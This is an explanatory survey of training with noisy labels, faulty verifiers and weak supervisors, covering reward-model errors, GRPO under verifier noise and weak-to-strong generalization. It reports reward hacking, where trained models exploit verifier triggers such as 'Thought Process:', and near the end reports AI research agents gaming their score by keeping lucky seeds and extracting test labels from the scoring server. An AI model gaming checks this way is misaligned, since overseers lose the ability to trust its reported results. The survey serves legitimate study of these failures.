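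Duan and colleagues make the reward model itself easier to interpret. Their version calculates each reward as a sum of separate factors, many of them close to zero, and they asked GPT-5 to describe the most important ones. A developer could check the descriptions for factors that shouldn't affect the reward, but there is the same risk that the descriptions make factors sound better than they are.

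### Why average accuracy understates the harm

Tests of reward models usually report average accuracy over a fixed set of answers, which can hide a serious fault. Duan and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with two billion weights, and it was right on 57% of comparisons in RM-Bench. It scored 76% on the easy comparisons but only 34% on the hard ones, where the worse answer was deliberately made longer and better formatted. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with answer length, compared with 0.12 for the version built from separate factors.

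Training a language model against such a reward model shifts its answers away from the mix in the test, because training favours high-scoring answers even when the scores are wrong. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a fault that earns it a higher score than any answer without the fault. The reward model would look almost perfect on a random test. But if the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will be faulty about 10% of the time. With 1,000 answers this rises to 63%, and with 8,192, the most that Aouad and colleagues used, the chosen answer is nearly always faulty.

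The size of a reward model's errors matters as well as their frequency. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model made 433 errors, in which it overrated the worse answer by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20. Their own model, which used seven-point labels, made 282 errors and never overrated the worse answer by more than about 2.5 points. Part of the difference in error size may come from scale, because multiplying every reward by ten would make the errors ten times as large without changing any ranking.

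Random noise creates some exploitable errors too. With limited data, some answers score too high by chance, and picking the highest-scoring answer tends to select them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as training moves a model further from its starting point, the true reward first rises and then levels off or falls. Developers therefore limit this distance, measured by how much the probabilities of the model's answers change. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

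The theory covers randomness in how raters decide close calls, which averages out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not. Extra comparisons would therefore justify a looser limit in the theory, even though the reward model would still score the overrated answers just as highly. To find those answers, a developer needs people who don't share the original raters' bias to judge new samples of the trained model's writing, especially its highest-scoring answers.

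## Reinforcement learning with faulty answer keys and verifiers

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The answer key may be wrong, for example if it gives 12 when the correct answer is 14. Or the key may be right but the verifier may compare an answer with it incorrectly, for example by rejecting "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Even when these errors corrupt the same share of rewards, they can affect training very differently.

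### One step of training

A common training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, the verifier marks every answer, and each answer gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

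### How verifier errors change the result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the verifier makes random mistakes. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. The difference, J = a − b, is Youden's index. If a share p of the model's answers are wrong, the verifier accepts a fraction

q = a(1 − p) + bp

of all answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, a correct answer has an average advantage of (a − q)/σ and a wrong one has (b − q)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives J/σ. When both kinds of error have the same rate η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor by which random flips shrink the differences between rules.

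To turn this into a prediction, Rad and colleagues treat each question as a choice between answering correctly and answering wrongly. A single adjustable number z controls the choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average push on z is proportional to p(1 − p) × J/σ, because a group needs both kinds of answer for training to compare them. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Writing λ for the size of the training steps, the result is

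rate of change of p = −λ × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is above zero, the share falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, the share doesn't change on average. If J is below zero, it rises until nearly every answer is wrong. The equation also implies that a model can't learn to answer a question it never gets right, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

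A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. When half the model's answers are wrong, the verifier accepts 60% of all answers, and σ is 0.49. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is then 0.6/0.49 = 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the model improves about 61% as fast as it would with a perfect one.

Rad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that training takes about 1/J times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, which would be 1.7 times here. Solving the equation gives the same figure for reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10%, but reducing them from 50% to 1% takes about three times as many steps. As wrong answers become rare, a perfect verifier's σ shrinks towards zero, which magnifies the remaining signal. The noisy verifier still rejects a tenth of correct answers, so its σ stays at about 0.3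 or above.

### Testing the equation

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then randomly reversed some of the results. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved on the first attempt after two passes through the training data. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

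| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The drop at −0.1 is surprisingly steep. As a partial explanation, Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit and automatically get no reward, which would lower J further.

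The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. On a question that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.19 for the strict verifier and 0.44 for the lenient one, so the model learns more than twice as fast with the strict verifier. The equation predicts that it learns faster with the lenient verifier once most of its answers are correct.

The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim that noise leaves the end point unchanged. The noisy runs were behind when training stopped, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up. Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the equation gives a final share of wrong answers above zero, and a lower J leaves that share closer to its starting value. Random errors then reduce final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

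### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, even though under this equation a random reward should teach a model nothing. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers.

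Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each piece of text. They showed that clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. This model often wrote its solutions as computer code without running it, which was associated with higher scores. Training with random rewards made it do this in over 90% of answers, up from 65%. Models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from random rewards. Rad and colleagues' equation leaves out the effect of clipping because they assume steps so small that it hardly matters.

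Other researchers dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and consider the question open. One possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates how such rewards could activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Its experiments used training data believed to be new to the Qwen models.

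The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* accepts that such gains may not reflect any real improvement in ability. It recommends including random rewards as a control when testing a new training method.

### Answer keys that are really wrong

Shao and colleagues had also trained the model on answer keys that were supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy came within 5% of what it reached with correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "incorrect" keys and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking software had failed to match the same answer in a different format.

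Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and removed any "incorrect" key that matched one. This eliminated 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the AI judge's decisions found no mistakes.

With only wrong keys left, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 10 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so learning the expected format could account for its whole improvement over the untrained model. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

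When half the answer keys were wrong, none of five newer algorithms, some designed for noisy or unstable rewards, was consistently better than plain GRPO. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys.

Using random numbers as answer keys was even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained version. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute to this. If one answer in sixteen happens to match a random key, that answer is almost certainly wrong, yet the division gives it an advantage of 3.9.

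Accidental human errors were harmful too. BIRD is a public dataset that pairs questions in English with the database queries that should answer them. Zhu and Kang took 600 of its training examples and corrected 372, and a second researcher checked each correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion weights, on both the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% higher with the corrections. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics results, because the errors were natural and the models were much larger than those in most studies of this kind.

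### Why random verifier errors are easier to tolerate

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion from experiments that randomly flipped unit test results. Gupta and Joshi resolve the apparent conflict with Zhu and Kang by pointing out that the two papers studied different kinds of error. If J is calculated separately for each question, Rad's equation suggests a more specific reason, but this is an inference, since Rad and colleagues didn't test wrong answer keys.

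A verifier that randomly accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6 on every question. Some rewards may be wrong, but on average the rewards for each question push the model towards the correct answer.

A wrong key behaves differently because its error is the same every time. The verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answers that match the key, so J on that question is minus the share of wrong answers that match.

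*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's own most common answer is used as the answer key. Out of 32 answers, 18 make the same mistake, 10 are correct and 4 contain other mistakes. Training rewards the 18, which makes their mistake more common and the correct answer rarer. None of the correct answers match the key, while 18 of the 22 wrong answers (82%) do, so J = −0.82.

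Averaging J over all questions hides this. If 80% of questions have perfect keys and 20% have keys like the one in the example, the average J is 0.64, slightly better than the random verifier's 0.6, even though the rewards favour the wrong answer on one question in five.

If the model never gives the wrong answer in the key, J is zero instead. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such keys *inactive*, and call a wrong key *active* if the model sometimes gives its answer. They trained a model on 800 problems. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8 before training. Training with 90% of the keys wrong but inactive raised the score to 36.2, because the model still learned from the correct keys. When 90% of the keys were wrong and active, the score fell to 21.7.

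### Why wrong keys don't always win

Rad's equation treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns from one question can outweigh a wrong key on another. With half the keys wrong, Yang's model scored about the same whether the wrong keys were active (35.5) or inactive (36.1), although J on the affected questions was negative with active keys and zero with inactive ones.

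Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect by comparing updates based on correct keys with updates based on the model's most common answers. In one batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

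The random errors cancelled because they pushed the weights in unrelated directions, while correct rewards on different questions partly pushed in the same direction. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of correct rewards, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they instead reversed the same fraction by a rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update pointed in the wrong direction.

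Gupta and Joshi describe an even harsher test, in which researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, making J equal to −1 on each. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals, but it failed to learn when half the questions had reversed rewards, which made the average J zero. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

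A negative J on some questions therefore doesn't ruin training as long as enough other questions have correct keys and the errors don't reinforce one another, but it can still reduce accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that the model trained on correct keys ended up more accurate, even though each update had looked almost the same as with faulty keys. They expect errors to build up when a model trains on the same questions many times, as Zhu and Kang's model did over three passes through the data.

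The effect of wrong keys also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong, while Llama models got worse results once 50% were wrong. In mathematics, the Llama model learned to match wrong keys nearly as fast as correct ones, often with reasoning that didn't support its answers. Training a Llama model beforehand on more mathematics and on worked reasoning made it much more tolerant of wrong keys. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used them.

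### Verifier errors that a model can exploit

The equation also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a given question. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong answers. If 30% of wrong answers contain the phrase and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, J is still 0.6 at the start.

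Training first removes the wrong answers without the phrase, because they never get a reward. The remaining wrong answers all contain the phrase, so the verifier accepts them all. J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and training favours the phrase over correct answers. A developer who measured J only at the start would expect the model to learn successfully.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested verifier errors in controlled experiments. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that got wrong answers accepted only half the time did little harm, because correct answers still earned more reward.

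Models have also found such triggers on their own. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the verifier was a language model, and it tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the answers it judged consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

The type of verifier therefore matters as well as its J. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Its errors would only slow training if they were random, but they can reverse training if they follow a pattern that the model being trained can learn to produce.

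Not every consistent error leads to exploitation, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a public set of programming tasks whose unit tests let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps inflated the training reward but hardly affected accuracy on new tasks, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. Unlike "Thought Process:", which works on every task, a wrong program that passes one task's incomplete test may not help with any other.

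### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows a and b, the formula that CleanRM applies to raters' marks also corrects rewards for random verifier errors:

corrected reward = (reward − b) / J.

For the verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Like the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues, this reward correction requires J to be above zero.

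Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used the formula to train AI agents that operate desktop software. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. They estimated a and b separately for each operating system, using trusted labels on a third of their own tasks, which they kept out of training. Success rates rose by an average of 12.6 points over the untrained agents, 5.1 points more than with uncorrected rewards.

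In plain GRPO, this correction would have no effect. Subtracting b from every reward in a group also lowers the average by b, and dividing by J also divides the standard deviation by J, so the advantages stay the same. Sumyk and Kosovan used an algorithm that doesn't standardise rewards within a group. Gupta and Joshi explain that versions for GRPO apply the correction after calculating the advantages.

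Reward correction also can't repair a wrong answer key, because average noise rates don't show which keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested a reward correction among other algorithms, and it didn't help, although they gave it the true noise rates.

Yang and colleagues instead try to replace the wrong keys during training. They noticed that early on, the model improved at a similar pace on questions with correct and incorrect keys, because what it learned from the correct keys carried over. Their method tracks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer becomes more frequent over time and matches the most common answer from earlier passes, the method uses it as the new key. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average test score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive errors and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones.

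The theory behind this method assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one in the key. This assumption is least plausible where the model has a firm misconception. The model's most common answer could then be wrong and still become more frequent, and the method might replace a correct key with it. When 90% of the keys were wrong and active, the method raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the model's starting score.

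Shen and colleagues use trusted labels to deal with such shared mistakes. They train a second model to judge solutions, with extra emphasis on common wrong answers and uncommon correct ones. This model then checks the most common answer to each new question. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one, and if it rejects both, the question gives no reward.

In one comparison, training the judge on the trusted labels reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%. Correcting the rewards in this way improved the main model's accuracy in all nine of Shen's experiments, for example from 56.1% to 59.4% for a small Qwen model on a set of competition problems. The labelled questions were separate from the ones used to train the main model, so the judge had to apply what it learned to new questions.

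Such a judge can become less reliable as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It therefore accepted 83% of the stronger model's wrong answers, and its J for that model would be positive only if it accepted more than 83% of the model's correct answers. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training.

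## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Both verifiers and human reviewers can miss more errors as the model they check improves. Training an AI system on a reviewer's labels might reduce its performance to the reviewer's level, or it might just show the system which task the reviewer has in mind and let it use everything it already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested which happens by using a small language model in place of the human reviewer.

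### How the experiment works

The experiment takes three training runs. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label fresh examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the *student*, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done, which gives the *strong ceiling*. All three models take a test with correct labels, and the *performance gap recovered* is

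PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would get 0. Random flips in the test labels don't change PGR on average, because they shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, 1 − 2η.

PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are, because it doesn't account for the student's accuracy before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small model to label data for a model 13 times its size. The small model answered 43.1% of general knowledge questions correctly. The larger model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. PGR is 0.83, although the weak labels raised the larger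 model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

### What the students learned

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The strong models outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Above 20% even for very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
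| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations |

The worst results came from the task closest to how developers actually train chatbots.

The confidence method mixes each weak label with the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a reply a 60% chance of breaking the policy and the student classifies it as compliant. With equal weights, the training target becomes 30%, which still favours the student's answer. The research group EleutherAI trained an 8-billion-weight student with a supervisor one-sixteenth its size and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence method beat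 ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which could be chance. Dropping suspicious labels, or retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers, didn't consistently help.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have copied its errors on at least 10% of cases. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen the whole dataset once. It couldn't have been memorising repeated examples, so it must have been learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

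Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

EleutherAI offers a Bayesian explanation. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rule better than the intended one, but a pretrained student starts with a strong prior towards the intended rule. A moderate number of labels is enough for the student to identify the task, but not enough to outweigh that prior. With enough labels, the student adopts the supervisor's rule, just as "true or confident" eventually overtook "true" in the example of the raters who approved confident falsehoods.

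Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that something similar can happen even when the student is no more capable than the teacher. In their linear model, a student gets too little signal from too few of the teacher's labels and can learn the teacher's noise from too many, so depending on the data, it may outperform the teacher only with an intermediate number. They cite a large study of language models in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training the student for too long, and says the teacher's confidence should match how often it is right.

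Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's advantage without using a prior. They point out that a weak model gives the same text the same label every time, so its error rate on any single case is either 0 or 1. The theorems for random and Massart noise therefore don't apply. The student benefits because wrongly labelled cases often resemble correctly labelled ones.

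The teacher is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student can improve on this rule by correcting some of its labels and by labelling reviews that the rule left unlabelled.

The argument for correction concerns all the positive reviews that the teacher labelled, where two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. It depends on two conditions.

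- *Robustness*: the student gives neighbours the same answer.
- *Expansion*: any large enough group of correctly labelled reviews has plenty of neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If the group makes up a share u of the first kind, its neighbours make up at least c × u of the second, for some constant c.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of these reviews, c is 0.8, and the student is right on 95% of the correctly labelled ones. By expansion, at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the mislabelled reviews are neighbours of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right, and by robustness the student gets these neighbours right too. Its total error is therefore at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 24% = 8.8%, less than half the teacher's. To copy the teacher's mistakes, the student would have to get many correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which would add more disagreements with the teacher's labels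 than it removed.

Extension works in much the same way. A review that calls a film "a triumph" gets no label, but paraphrases of it that say "incredible" do. A robust student that fits the labels well will also do well on the unlabelled reviews if those have enough labelled neighbours.

Lang and colleagues checked this on real film reviews. Their student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's numerical summary of each review. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

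| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Correction failed on positive reviews. The teacher was wrong on a third of them, and the mislabelled reviews had fewer links to correctly labelled ones. This is consistent with the theory, which put the upper limit on the student's error at 37% for positive reviews and 5% for negative ones. Extension worked for both kinds, because it only had to beat guessing, which would have been wrong half the time. The values of c are uncertain, because computing c exactly is impractical and the search Lang and colleagues used could have missed the worst group of reviews.

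A student that only counts words fails, because it can match every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" without learning anything about the other reviews. The conditions therefore depend on the student as much as on the labels. In the pharmacy's case, a student that treats "400 mg before bed" and "two tablets before bed" as meaning almost the same thing might flag both, although the employee marked only the first as a violation. But a large network can also tell the two apart, which lets it fit all the employee's labels, including the mistakes.

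### Pretraining and inherited errors

A student model learns which cases are alike mostly from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating the true rule as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the student as another direction that training gradually turns. A student that starts at random is almost at right angles to the true rule. For the hard rules the paper considers, it learns essentially nothing from a number of labels proportional to the number of dimensions, even if every label is correct.

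Pretraining starts the student closer to the truth. Once it is close enough, the correct part of the training signal pulls it towards the truth with a strength of at least μ times the remaining distance, while the supervisor's bias pushes it away with a strength of at most φ. The student is guaranteed to get closer only while the distance is greater than φ/μ, so it improves at first and then levels off at a distance set by the supervisor's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different framework, where training on biased weak labels does not converge on the true function.

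Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors but later ones succeeded, and the transition was fairly sharp. Pretraining seems to matter a great deal for language models, though it isn't necessary in every setting, since the linear students of Zeinalpour and Najafi had none.

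The size of the supervisor's error matters less than its kind. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that learn a linear rule from a fixed representation of each case. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest version,

student's squared error = its error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent.

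In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two scenarios, but the student's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the larger error falls within what the student learns or outside it. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same division in another linear model, where the student copies errors one for one within what it learns and filters them out elsewhere. It also finds that features the teacher can't represent limit how well the student can perform.

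If a supervisor's errors follow a simple shortcut, such as "mentions milligrams" or "sounds confident", any capable student would inherit them in full because it can represent the shortcut. A small model's more haphazard mistakes may have no counterpart in the student's representation, so the student may not inherit them.

Li and Cai proved that a developer can't tell from unlabelled data whether a student is better or worse than its supervisor. They describe two worlds with the same cases, supervisors' labels and trained students, but the student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. A developer can tell with correct labels, and the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation. The proofs cover linear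 learners, so they may be only a rough guide to fine-tuning a whole network.

### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to have AI agents find better training methods. The supervisor was a chat model with half a billion weights, and the student was a base model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better, and the test included comparisons from datasets that neither model had trained on. Two other tasks were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct.

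Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels,
- training only on the confident ones,
- drawing answers out of the student without any labels,
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, each with a different vague starting idea and a forum for sharing results. They could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

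Several of their methods resemble older ideas about noisy labels. One reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the weak labels that best fitted the strong model's internal representation, judged partly by whether similar examples had the same label. Another reached 0.68 by training first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them.

#### Modelling the supervisor's errors case by case

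A third method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each comparison. It first asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both answer orders, and turns the replies into a prior probability that answer A is better. It then fits two functions that predict how often the supervisor picks A, one for when A is better and one for when B is better, from features such as the supervisor's confidence and how stable the strong model's replies are. No correct labels are available, so the method chooses the functions that make the supervisor's labels most probable given the strong model's prior.

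Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On comparisons like this one, the supervisor picks A 90% of the time when A is better and 20% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better falls to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 23%,

so the student trains mostly towards B. On a harder comparison, where the two rates are 55% and 45%, the same label lowers the probability only to 66%. After training on these probabilities, the student replaces the untrained model as the source of the prior, and the method repeats the calculation. It does this twice.

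CleanRM also estimates error rates case by case, but it learns them from trusted labels, while this method relies on the strong model's own predictions. It can therefore correct the supervisor only where the strong model already favours the correct label. When both models make the same mistake, the method increases confidence in the wrong label.

#### Limits of the result

The researchers applied two of the best methods to the other tasks, retuning their settings without changing the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human-tuned result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code.

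The team also tried the case-by-case method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, within the noise. According to the full report, this was the method with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues explain that the base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have helped.

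The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct test labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

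Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. But even an agent that doesn't cheat selects methods that happen to suit the test if it can make unlimited submissions, so 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and programming are better evidence that the best method works, though only for one pair of small models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a related test in which a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. According to Anthropic, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But benchmarks and automated audits measured the progress, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to judge answers that were beyond it.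 Chen and colleagues distinguish these ten faults from tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer rarely has to rely on weak labels alone. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared ways to spend a fixed budget when a good label costs $1 and a weak one costs 10 cents. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three language tasks.

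| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, nine labels in ten were weak, but at these prices the good ones still took roughly half the money.

If the weak labels contained only random flips, a good label would be worth a roughly fixed number of weak ones, so the same kind of label would be better value at nearly every budget. The switch to good labels is consistent with the student learning the task quickly from weak labels but then being limited by their systematic errors. Burns and colleagues saw the same benefit from combining the two. On a set of language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the student's internal representation was 72% accurate. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels beforehand raised this to 78%, close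 to the 82% from fine-tuning on correct labels throughout.

Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On a broad test of knowledge, about 1,000 good labels didn't reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. For GPT-4o-mini, 16 were enough. A small set of careful labels therefore becomes more useful as models improve, at least for tasks the model already understands.

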